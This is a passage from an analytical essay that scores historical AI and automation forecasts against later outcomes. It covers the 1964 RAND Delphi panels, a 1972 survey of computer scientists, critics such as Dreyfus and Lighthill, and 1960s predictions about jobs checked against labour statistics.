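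They used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. After each round, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind the unusual ones, and invite people to revise their own. RAND developed the method because experts who meet in person tend to defer to good talkers, defend what they have already said in public and drift towards the majority. The summaries use the median and the quartiles. A quarter of the answers fall before the lower quartile and a quarter fall after the upper quartile, so half lie between them. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, the same Helmer) describes a version in which anyone whose answer falls outside that middle half has to defend it or reconsider.

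Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 returned at least one questionnaire. They divided these people into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Just over half of the respondents were RAND employees or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, and the mathematician Richard Hamming. Engineers were the largest group, followed by physical scientists. None of the four founders appears among the 31 outsiders who let RAND print their names, so the forecasts about intelligent machines came mostly from well-informed people in other fields.

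The science panel's first questionnaire asked for inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the replies into 49 items, including chemical control over heredity. In the second round, each panelist spread 100 percentage points over a series of time periods according to when he expected an invention. Gordon and Helmer then calculated the year by which he gave it an even chance of happening. For chemical control over heredity, the median year was 1993, and the quartiles, 1982 and 2033, were 51 years apart.

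In the third round the panel learned that its members agreed this would happen but disagreed about when. Anyone with an unusually early or late date had to explain it. The median moved to 2000 and the spread shrank to 26 years. In the last round the panelists read the main argument for a later date, which was that doctors would have to intervene while the embryo was out of reach in the womb, so they would first need to learn to grow embryos outside it. The median stayed at 2000, and the quartiles moved in to 1990 and 2010.

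Across all the repeated questions, the final spread of answers was typically five-eighths (about 63%) of the original. The automation panel converged least, with a typical final spread of 73% of the original.

Much of this convergence may have come from changes in the panels and the questions rather than from experts learning anything, so it doesn't necessarily make the answers more likely to be right. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in its four rounds. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 26 people, of whom only four answered every round and eleven answered just one. Gordon and Helmer also reworded many items between rounds to remove ambiguities. The heredity item began as "control over heredity" and ended as control over "some hereditary defects", a much easier goal. The median for widespread use of drugs that alter personality went from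 2050 to 2000 to 1983 within a few months, as the wording became more precise.

Anonymity doesn't remove social pressure either, as Gordon and Helmer admitted, because people still see where the majority stands. *Delphi Critique*, a mid-1970s book criticizing the method, illustrates what it calls "specious consensus" with the autokinetic effect, in which people in a dark room see a fixed point of light appear to move. If they hear each other's estimates of how far it moved, the estimates converge, although the light never moved. Forecasts made in 1964 for 1990 can converge in the same way. The space panel's quartiles were very close together for events in the following fifteen years, but its forecasts still implied a permanent base on the Moon by 1984.

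### What the automation panel expected

The automation panel dated 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer showed most of the medians only as peaks on a chart, but they gave exact years for some items elsewhere in the report: 1974 for air traffic control that tracks every aircraft, 1979 for widespread automatic decision-making in management, 1990 for a machine with a very high IQ, and 2010 for a direct link between brain and computer. Because the chart is in order of date, the medians for the other items in the table must lie between those years. The errors are rough because few of the items have a clear date of arrival.

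| Development | Median date | Outcome by 2026 | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated look-up of legal information | 1974–1979 | Commercial service from 1973 | Slightly too late, if anything |
| Language translator with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016 for major languages | About 40 |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | In one narrow field by 1979, in general use only recently | None, or more than 30 |
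| Widespread robot services, including "household slaves" | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from 2002, no general servants | 36+ for servants |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest | 33 or more |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in some cities since 2020, no automated highways | 10–30 for the cars |

The legal forecast was the best of the six. Lexis, a service that let lawyers search the full text of court decisions from a terminal, opened in 1973. It needed a lot of storage and fast word matching, and computers were already improving quickly at both.

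The panel expected translation almost as soon. The science panel, which answered a similar question without the condition about grammar, expected it in the early 1970s. A critical report ended US government funding for machine translation in 1966, but Helmer's *Prospects of Technological Progress* (1967), a paper for a conference in Tokyo, still listed automated translation among the things that were "virtually certain" by 2000. Free translation services existed on the web by 2000, but their grammar was often terrible and became reliable only after the large providers switched to neural networks around 2016. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a look back at the study for RAND, Bauman (2020) counted translation among the predictions that had come true. That is fair if one ignores the predicted date, but an undated forecast of translation would have been of little use in 1964.

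The score for medical symptoms depends on whether the item required widespread use. By 1979 a Stanford program called MYCIN was recommending treatment for certain infections about as well as specialists did, but hospitals never used it routinely. Several other items on the list mention widespread use and this one doesn't, so on a literal reading the panel was right. In the last round the panel had considered an objection that bacteria and viruses keep adapting, so someone would have to keep revising such a program's rules. That was a sensible worry, but only one of the reasons MYCIN stayed in the laboratory.

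Gordon and Helmer seem to have been unsure when to expect robots. The chart's order puts robot services between 1979 and 1990, but their sketch of the future mentions household robots only under the year 2100. Despite what Yann LeCun says about fully autonomous driving, the panel was less wrong about cars than about translation, because some taxis do carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. In 1967 Helmer gave automated highways "a good chance" by 2000, but nobody has automated the highways themselves.

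These six results are not independent tests of the panel's judgement. Translating a sentence, reading a patient's symptoms, tidying a house and driving a car all require a machine to recognise patterns in messy data, so a panellist who expected researchers to solve pattern recognition soon would have dated all four too early. Helmer considered it a weakness of the method that panels judged each development in isolation, even though one development can make another much more likely.

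The RAND panels expected some developments too late. The automation panel put centralised wire-tapping last of its 25 items, with a median of about 2024 or later, but intelligence agencies were intercepting communications on a huge scale long before that. Bauman points out that Gordon and Helmer's forecast of 8 billion people by 2100 was about 80 years too late. The panels were too early mainly about machines that had to understand language or act in the physical world, which is also where Samuel went wrong.

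### The machine with an IQ above 150

The IQ item comes closest to a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, but it began as a more ambitious question. In the second round, the automation panel had to say when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". The science panel got nearly the same question and seems to have agreed that this would not happen within fifty years, if ever.

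Gordon and Helmer then replaced the question for the automation panel, asking instead when there would be a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they added that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The panel also read a minority argument that the machine would come within twenty years because researchers would have solved generalised pattern recognition by then. The median moved from 1995 to 1990, and the upper quartile from 2025 to 2000.

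Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording can increase agreement. The new wording made the question easier to score, but it also changed the event the panel was forecasting. A machine could answer every question in an IQ test and still be unable to run a shop, let alone be the most significant intelligence on earth. The fall of the upper quartile from "never" to 2025 is therefore very weak evidence that the doubters had changed their minds.

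A score of 150 is very high. On a test scaled so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one person in 2,300 reaches it. The early program that solved analogy puzzles from IQ tests would not have counted, because it handled only one type of puzzle and people had to describe the figures to it in code. A modern scorer would also have to worry about something that nobody on the panel could have foreseen. AI models learn from enormous amounts of text from the internet, which includes published IQ tests and their answers, so a high score on one of those may only show a good memory. A fair trial would use new questions that human volunteers had also taken. (Even then the score would be a little odd, since some IQ tests give credit for repeating long strings of digits, which is hard for people and trivial for a computer.)

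Models that could read a page of print and diagrams came into general use in 2023, so the forecast is very unlikely to have come true before then, which was 33 years after the median date. It had almost certainly come true by September 2026, because a system like GPT-6 Astra, which can solve mathematical problems that take specialists days, is unlikely to fail at number series and analogies. Under the rule about comprehension, the machine only has to answer the questions, so it does not matter whether it really understands them.

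The RAND panelists did give probabilities, which makes it possible to ask how surprised they should have been. Several questionnaires asked both for the year by which an event had a 50% chance and for the year by which the panelist was 90% confident of it. Gordon and Helmer found that the 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. The IQ machine's median date was 26 years after 1964, so the rule puts its 90% year at about

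1964 + 1.8 × 26 ≈ 2011.

The rule is an average over many items and may not fit this one well. If it is roughly right, the typical panelist gave at most a 10% chance to what actually happened. For translation, the same rule gives a 90% year between 1982 and 1991, at least 25 years too early. Both results suggest that the panelists were overconfident as well as too optimistic, though two items are not enough to measure their calibration.

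Helmer's own forecast was slightly different. He thought it "very probable" that by 2000 highly intelligent machines would work as effective collaborators with scientists and engineers. He was wrong about 2000, but his forecast describes 2026 rather well. Levent Alpöge, for example, spent months working with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer had listed the idea of computers as colleagues among the suggestions that surprised them.

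### The 1972 survey of computer scientists

The earliest known survey about human-level machines themselves covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973, and Muehlhauser takes the figures from a paper that Firschein and colleagues published the same year. The question was when there would be computing systems "exhibiting intelligence at [the] adult human level". About 27% of the respondents expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

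Twenty years from 1972 is 1992, and fifty years is 2022. Only 27% of the respondents had named a date by 1992, but 59% had by 2022, so the middle respondent's date lay somewhere between the two. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over its thirty years, the median was about

1992 + 30 × (50 − 27) / 32 ≈ 2014.

Nothing shows that they were spread evenly, and people who answer such questions like round numbers, so 2014 is only a rough guide.

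Most of the respondents predicted human-level machines too early. No machine had the general intelligence of an adult in 1992, and hardly anyone thought one did in 2022. The 42% who chose "more than 50 years" were right, but that was also the safest answer, since it covered every date from 2023 onwards and presumably "never" as well.

Compared with these answers, the famous predictions look optimistic but not absurd. Minsky's 1967 forecast and Good's central date of 1994 both fall near the end of the first twenty years or shortly after. If the middle group was spread evenly, about a third of the respondents expected human-level machines by 1997, the later end of Minsky's range, so a large minority of his field shared his view. A smaller minority shared Simon's view, as it is usually read, that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" by 1980.

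The survey gives another reason to distrust the *Life* article of 1970. Darrach reported that fifteen years was a common estimate among researchers, which would mean 1985. Two years later, at most 27% of the computer scientists surveyed expected human-level machines even by 1992. Darrach may have talked mainly to enthusiasts, and researchers may have become a little less optimistic by 1972, but he wasn't describing the typical view of the field.

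So the surviving quotations do exaggerate how optimistic AI researchers were, but the average researcher was not necessarily a good forecaster. Most of the 67 respondents named dates that have since passed without the event. The 1960s can still serve as a warning, but the typical error looks closer to a decade or two than to half a century.

### What small panels can show

Both surveys had few respondents, which limits what they can show. In the automation panel's last round, a quarter of the replies came from about five people, so two or three newcomers with firm views could have moved a quartile by years. One RAND respondent complained that he would rather have the opinion of one expert than that of several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". Gordon and Helmer agreed that their panelists weren't equally competent on every item and suggested that future respondents rate their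 own expertise.

The 1972 survey was larger than the 1964 one, and its respondents knew the subject better. Of those respondents, 59% expected human-level machines by 2022. Even if they were a random sample of a much larger field, that figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The true share could have been 47%, in which case the field's median forecast was later than 2022 and had not failed by that year. The respondents probably weren't a random sample, and people who thought a lot about human-level machines may have been more willing to answer.

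The respondents apparently couldn't state their confidence, so the 27% is a share of respondents, not a 27% probability. A forecaster who used the group's shares as probabilities would have earned a Brier score of (0.27 − 0)² = 0.07 for 1992, which is good. For 2022 the score would have been (0.59 − 0)² = 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%.

A single survey also can't show how stable the answers were. The RAND panels moved some of their dates by decades within a few months when the wording changed, and "intelligence at the adult human level" can be interpreted in many ways. Repeating the question every few years would have shown whether respondents kept moving their dates later as the work got harder. Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on the subject until 2005.

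## The sceptics of the 1960s and early 1970s

Events can disprove the claim that machines will never do something, but they can't confirm it, because there is always more time. Anyone can check a forecast of "not within ten years", but a good record on such forecasts may not mean much. Someone who answered no to every ambitious prediction about AI in 1960 would have had an excellent record by 1985 without knowing anything about computers. The sceptics of the 1960s therefore deserve credit mainly where they said which problems would be hard, and why.

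### Dreyfus's objection to the programs of 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known critique. His brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, which hired Hubert through him to evaluate Newell and Simon's research (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quoted Simon's four ten-year predictions for 1967 and hoped that researchers would meet when the time was up to compare them with reality. He thought AI kept repeating a pattern of quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He found this pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, but not in pattern recognition, which had never had an easy early success.

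Dreyfus thought that programs worked wherever someone could list the possibilities in advance and have a machine go through them. Nobody can do this for betting on horses. A bettor usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program would never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Dreyfus thought that people keep such facts on the fringes of consciousness until one matters.

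Dreyfus found a similar gap in problem solving. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its way through logic puzzles by ignoring inessential steps. But before the program ran, they had themselves sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the part that took insight.

Dreyfus borrowed an example about translation from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem. The example is the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. Any reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and called the idea of supplying a computer with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus concluded that a computer could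 translate only if someone programmed it to learn about the world. But he didn't expect learning programs to solve the problem, because he thought that learning a language required the same human abilities.

Dreyfus gave no dates. The closest he came to a forecast was to say that the recent slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near".

This has held up very well as a judgement on the programs of 1965. Researchers kept writing rules and search procedures by hand for decades and got useful results mainly in narrow fields. The systems that translate and recognise faces in 2026 learned to do so from enormous numbers of examples. A language model interprets the sentence about the pen correctly because it learned from so much text about boxes and playpens, though nobody gave it a rule about their sizes. Translation does require knowledge of the world, as Bar-Hillel argued, but he was wrong to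 think that no imaginable program could have it.

### The chess argument and the game of 1967

Chess is hard for a program because the number of possible move sequences grows so quickly. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Checkers is more manageable, since players must capture when they can and the pieces block each other. Newell and Simon hoped to find rules of thumb for discarding most chess moves while keeping the good ones, and believed that masters used such rules, perhaps unconsciously.

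Dreyfus doubted this. One player they had asked to think aloud began by saying he noticed an undefended rook. People seem to consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so he can hardly have found the rook by going through every possibility on the board. Dreyfus concluded that players use a sense of the whole position to "zero in" on a promising area, and only then start counting out moves. Programs could only count out moves, and they did it badly. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote.

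That stopped being true in 1967, when Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. The program also won tournament games against people that year.

Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess described the programs of 1965, so the defeat refuted less than people often suppose. People sometimes retell the remark as a prediction that no program would ever play well. But he also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He added that for chess this was only a practical objection, since a machine could in principle calculate everything. That objection no longer holds. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997, and nobody now has a realistic chance against the best programs. Dreyfus may well have been right about how people play, but he had no good reason to think that a machine had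 to play the same way.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, had made a similar complaint in 1968. In the part of his reply reprinted in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accuses Dreyfus, fairly in the case of chess, of treating his own failure to imagine how a program might work as evidence that none could.

### What Dreyfus meant by "digital computers"

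Dreyfus often wrote about what digital computers cannot do. Muehlhauser takes this as shorthand for digital computers running 1960s-style programs. Parts of the text support this reading. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer could therefore in principle simulate it by solving the equations for its chemistry. He objected that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

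Other passages are hard to read so charitably. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four kinds and thought that significant progress in two of them must await "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes his closing advice to think in the long run of "non-digital automata". This claim failed, since the leading AI systems of 2026 run on digital chips and were built without simulating the brain's chemistry. Artificial neural networks copy the brain only in crude outline, with many simple units whose connections change during training, but this has been enough for translation and many other tasks.

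Dreyfus had seen an early hint of this. Most programs of the time recognised letters by features that a programmer had chosen, but he mentioned one, by Uhr and Vossler, that generated and evaluated its own. He granted that it showed the problem could be partly solved, but thought that nobody had tested it enough, since it recognised only five letters. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother distinguished researchers who relied on logic and problem solving from those who relied on statistics and learning. The 1965 critique applies much better to the first group.

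Later writers disagree about how much credit Dreyfus deserves. McCorduck's history of AI gave Muehlhauser the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly and knew little about the field, and that researchers were right to ignore him. Muehlhauser expected to agree, but when he read Dreyfus's paper he found it largely correct and "quite impressive in hindsight". He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965, but say that Dreyfus pushed them to extremes and failed to foresee that researchers would develop new methods. The favourable verdict seems right about his diagnosis, though McCorduck's is easier to understand for someone who starts from the chess, or from a title that compares researchers to alchemists.

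### Taube's impossibility proof and Shannon's doubts

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had attacked AI in a book four years earlier. He thought a theorem of Kurt Gödel's ruled out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser, who gave up on the book after four chapters, points out that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so machines might be too. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. He even seemed to argue that machine learning is impossible, while admitting that programs had already learned to play games such as checkers. He put no time limit on his claims. The one about learning was false when he published it, and good automatic translation has since refuted the one about translation.

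Claude Shannon, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, was much more careful. At a panel discussion in 1961 he said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but only with an exact description of the brain, which nobody had. He also said that computers did one small operation at a time, while a large fraction of the brain's cells seemed to be active at once. A single wrong connection in a computer would generally cause errors, but many brain cells could fail without a complete breakdown.

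Shannon therefore suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need "a different type of computer", in which groups of components would have jobs that people could easily describe but single components would not. He asked whether engineers could design a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes a modern neural network well, because its knowledge is spread over a huge number of connections. Shannon seems to have expected the hardware to be new, and he was partly right, since the chips that run these networks do thousands of operations at once. But they are still digital computers, and the diffuse organisation he described is in the software.

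In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. This was too hopeful, unless one counts the early expert systems. He expected nothing spectacular from imitating nerve cells "within the next decade or two", unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough. He was right about this, since neural networks had achieved little of practical importance by 1983. He thought the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came, and in 2026 people are arguing about whether it has come.

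### ALPAC and Lighthill

Two official reviews had more influence than any of these critics, because they affected funding. The first came from ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that examined machine translation. John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, chaired it. Dreyfus reports that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on the subject in ten years. In 1966 ALPAC found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

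ALPAC did not say how many years it meant, but "immediate" can hardly mean more than ten. On that reading, the forecast was right. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran on Russian scientific papers around 1970, but its output was rough, and ALPAC meant useful translation without human editing. RAND's automation panel, which had expected grammatical translation in the 1970s, did far worse. But ALPAC's forecast was much easier than that of Bar-Hillel, who ruled out high-quality automatic translation altogether.

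In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for an outsider's view of the whole field. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the same multiplication of possibilities that makes chess hard. He found that programs did fairly well when they were given a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject, and badly when they were meant to be general. He looked about 25 years ahead and refused to speculate beyond 2000, so his forecasts are easier to score than Dreyfus's.

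| Lighthill's claim | Horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge are unrealistic | 2000 | Right |
| Flexible teaching programs that use ordinary language are premature | The 1970s | Right |
| AI will split into applied automation and the study of the brain | About 1997 | Partly right by then, since reversed |
| Reading handwriting appears "completely out of reach" | None | Wrong by the mid-1990s, when banks used machines to read handwritten cheques |
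| Programs can learn to recognise speech only for tiny vocabularies | None | Wrong by 1997, when dictation software handled tens of thousands of words |
| Prospects are poor for translation programs versatile enough to sell | None | Roughly right until 2000, wrong since |

Lighthill's forecasts were most accurate on general intelligence. Scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000, and he was right not to believe them. He was less accurate on particular tasks, because he assumed that the combinatorial explosion would defeat almost any program that had to learn. Statistical methods got round it for handwriting and speech within the 25 years his forecast covered. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the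 field and referred to no specific papers.

Both reviews may have helped make their own forecasts come true. US agencies stopped paying for machine translation research, and British confidence in AI did not recover for almost a decade. But work continued in other countries, and still nobody had reliable general machine translation in the 1980s, so the cuts probably explain only part of the delay.

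### What a careful reader could have known in 1965

By 1965 some of the optimists' shorter forecasts had already failed. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, claimed that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years, but they were not doing so by then. In 1957 a translation researcher promised a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimate Bar-Hillel knew of was that a reliable print reader was five years away. Both periods had passed when Dreyfus collected these examples. He chose these few examples to make a point, but anyone could check them.

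Readers could also have checked the reported successes. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby had written that Gelernter's program found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus looked it up and found that the proof was of an elementary theorem, that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and that it went back to Pappus, in about 300 AD.

Taube's argument was easy to reject at the time because programs were already doing one of the things he thought impossible. Dreyfus was harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues think that people in 1965 had fair reasons to find him implausible, since he had no background in AI, he contradicted those who did, and philosophy outside logic had contributed little to the field. But they argue that computer scientists should at least have accepted that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of excitement and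 stalling continued.

A careful reader might have gone further and separated his two claims. The record of existing programs supported his claim about existing methods. His doubts about digital computers in general had much weaker support, because he had conceded that such a machine could in principle simulate the brain, and his remaining objection was largely about speed at a time when computers were getting faster every year. That reader could have seen this weakness, but could not have known how researchers would overcome the objection or how long they would take.

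Some people resisted the optimism at the time. At the 1961 discussion, Pierce said he was no expert on computers. McCarthy called Pierce's general picture "almost completely false", and Minsky offered bets on what an IBM 704 might eventually do. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists himself if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, though he can't be sure because he knows how things turned out. Lighthill's example partly supports this guess, because he came to the field as an outsider and was sceptical after two months of reading and asking questions. But he did not foresee that machines would be reading handwritten cheques within 25 years.

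## Forecasts of jobs, working hours and output against the record

People could doubt that machines would ever think and still expect them to put millions out of work, because machines could do jobs such as welding car doors without being intelligent. Richard Bellman, the mathematician who had called Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions sensationalist, wrote two papers at RAND in 1964 expressing worry about jobs. In *On the Explosion of Automation*, he argued that automation would spread even without computers, but that computers made its effects stronger. He expected automation to remove many jobs from industry and wanted training for displaced workers. In *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, he predicted that machines would take over more and more routine occupations, and that people would have to move into personal services and certain professions. He thought it was wishful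 to leave the problem to resolve itself.

### What people expected in 1964

The fear of losing jobs to machines dates back to at least 1930, when the economist John Maynard Keynes worried that "technological unemployment" would temporarily outpace the creation of new jobs (Akst, 2013, *Automation Anxiety*). In 1964 people had new reason to worry, because American unemployment had been above 5% in every year since 1958.

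In March 1964 a group of activists, economists and scientists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the group's term for the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The group argued that cybernated industry had almost unlimited capacity and needed less and less human labour. Most people get their income through wages, so a society that needed few workers would have plenty of goods but many people with no money to buy them. The group's best-known proposal was to give everyone an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. It also called for a huge public works programme, much more low-cost housing, new uses for old military bases and a higher tax on excess profits.

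The memorandum set no date for any of this. Output per hour of work had risen by more than 3.5% a year in the early 1960s, faster than before, and the group took this as a sign that cybernation had begun.

The New Zealand newspaper the Press, in *Gloomy Reading on Automation* (1964), reported an estimate that the United States needed 3.75 million new jobs every year until 1970. That many would employ the growing workforce, replace the jobs lost to automation and bring unemployment down to 4%.

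RAND's automation panel expected the automation of office work and services to displace 25% of the then-current workforce. The median date on Gordon and Helmer's chart is between 1974 and 1979, probably near the beginning of that period. Almost all the panelists considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third of them expected social upheavals to accompany it, while the majority thought suitable countermeasures would prevent severe disruption.

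The panelists proposed and rated ten countermeasures. They preferred creating new types of jobs and retraining people, and ranked laws to protect household and service jobs from automation last. They thought a law shortening the working week by 20% was fairly likely to pass but would reduce unemployment only slightly. Gordon and Helmer were gloomier. They wrote that only "the very ablest people" were likely to be needed to manage the new economy, that earning a living might become a privilege, and that the lives of the majority might become "economically useless".

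Arthur Samuel made a milder forecast for 1984. He expected the number of factory workers to "drop precipitously", with most of them moving into services and a few designing and maintaining the machines that had replaced them. He thought the working week would shrink to four days but unemployment would still be a problem. He added that making such a dire prediction would help prevent it from coming true.

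Optimists and pessimists mostly agreed about what the machines would do, and both were certain that a revolution was coming, though the United States had only about 16,000 computers at the time. They disagreed about whether people would enjoy the result. Saffo, in *The Future of Work*, recalls that forecasters in the mid-1960s expected displaced workers to enter a "leisure society". The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes a forecast that people would in effect be "independently wealthy", and also quotes the dean of Washington's cathedral, who worried more about automation than about nuclear war.

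### Simon's argument from comparative advantage

Herbert Simon's 1960 essay, which contains his remark about "any work that a man can do", also explains why he didn't expect mass unemployment. According to Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), a book's editors had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985.

Simon borrowed the principle of comparative advantage from the theory of trade: work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. Suppose an office has letters to write and customers to advise. In an hour, a machine can write 100 letters or advise 4 customers, and a person can write 4 letters or advise 2 customers. The machine is 25 times as good at letters but only twice as good with customers. The office has one machine, one person, an eight-hour day and 16 customers,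 and it can divide the work in two ways:

- The machine advises the customers, which takes four hours, and writes 400 letters in the other four. The person writes 32 letters, so the office sends 432.
- The person advises all 16 customers, and the machine writes letters all day. The office sends 800.

The office therefore does much better if it keeps the person on to advise customers, even though the machine is the better adviser. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* summarises Simon's more general conclusion, from a 1965 book, that an economy can have full employment of both people and machines, whatever their relative productivity.

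Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do as long as machine time is scarce, but it doesn't ensure a wage they can live on. In the same office, an hour that the person spends with customers saves half an hour of machine time, so the office will pay at most half of what an hour of the machine costs. If the machine costs $10 an hour, the person can earn up to $5. If it costs $1, the person can earn at most 50 cents, less than the 1964 federal minimum wage of $1.25. Anyone who believed both that machines would soon do any work and that they would become extremely cheap should have been more worried than Simon was.

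Simon predicted very well which jobs would remain, mostly work in rough surroundings or face to face with people. He pointed out that machines had already replaced people as a source of power and in many simple, repetitive tasks for eye and hand. He also expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it. Langlois judged in 2002 that the predictions in this essay had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

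But that success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. In 1985, people kept most kinds of work because machines could not do it at any price. Nobody has yet tested how comparative advantage affects wages when machines can do nearly everything.

Langlois added his own argument that, even if AI improved, it would still make economic sense to build machines that were brilliant at one thing and useless at others, so people would keep the tasks that need judgement in unclear situations. This was reasonable in 2002 but looks weaker in 2026, when a single language model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer, and its owner pays little extra for each new use.

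### The commission of 1966

The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a subcommittee's hearings, reprints several competing bills to create a commission on automation. By July 1964 the subcommittee had heard about 26 witnesses. A year earlier, Senator Jacob Javits had introduced a resolution that described the readjustment of displaced workers as a major national problem, caused by automation but also by factory relocations and changes in what people bought. The commission would have to describe the technical changes likely in the next ten years and determine how they were related to overall unemployment.

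The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported in early 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Its members included Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. In their view, new machines strongly affected who lost their jobs, but total unemployment depended mainly on spending by people, firms and the government. They agreed that technical change had become faster, but they saw no sharp break with the past and expected none in the next ten years.

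To help people who did lose their jobs, the commissioners recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families, public jobs for those who could not find other work, and two years of free education after high school. Some of this was close to what the *Triple Revolution* group wanted, although the commissioners rejected the group's forecast.

The two groups disagreed about whether more spending could reduce unemployment or whether automation had already made too many workers unnecessary. The next few years were a fairly good test. Congress cut taxes in 1964, and military spending on the Vietnam War rose soon afterwards. Unemployment fell from 5.7% in 1963 to 3.8% in 1966 and stayed below 4% until the end of the decade, while firms kept buying computers and automatic machinery.

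Total employment grew by only about 1.6 million a year between 1964 and 1970. The estimate that the country needed 3.75 million new jobs a year included replacements for jobs that automation destroyed, so the slower growth doesn't strictly refute it. But unemployment fell below the 4% target within two years, so either the estimate was much too high or automation destroyed far fewer jobs than assumed.

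### What the official figures show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has measured employment in much the same way since before 1964, so its figures allow a rough test of the longer forecasts. In the table, 2025 is the last full year.

| US series | 1964 | 1984 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 7.5% | 4.0% | About 4.3% |
| Share of people aged 16 and over who have a job | 55.7% | 59.5% | 64.4% | Just under 60% |
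| Manufacturing jobs | 16 million | 18 million | 17 million | Under 13 million |
| Manufacturing's share of non-farm payroll jobs | 27% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Average paid weekly hours, private-sector workers below supervisor level | 38.5 | 35.1 | 34.3 | About 33.7 |

A larger share of Americans had jobs in 2025 than in 1964, so a majority had not become economically useless. Unemployment went above 9% in the early 1980s and again after the 2008 financial crisis, but it came down both times and shows no upward trend over sixty years.

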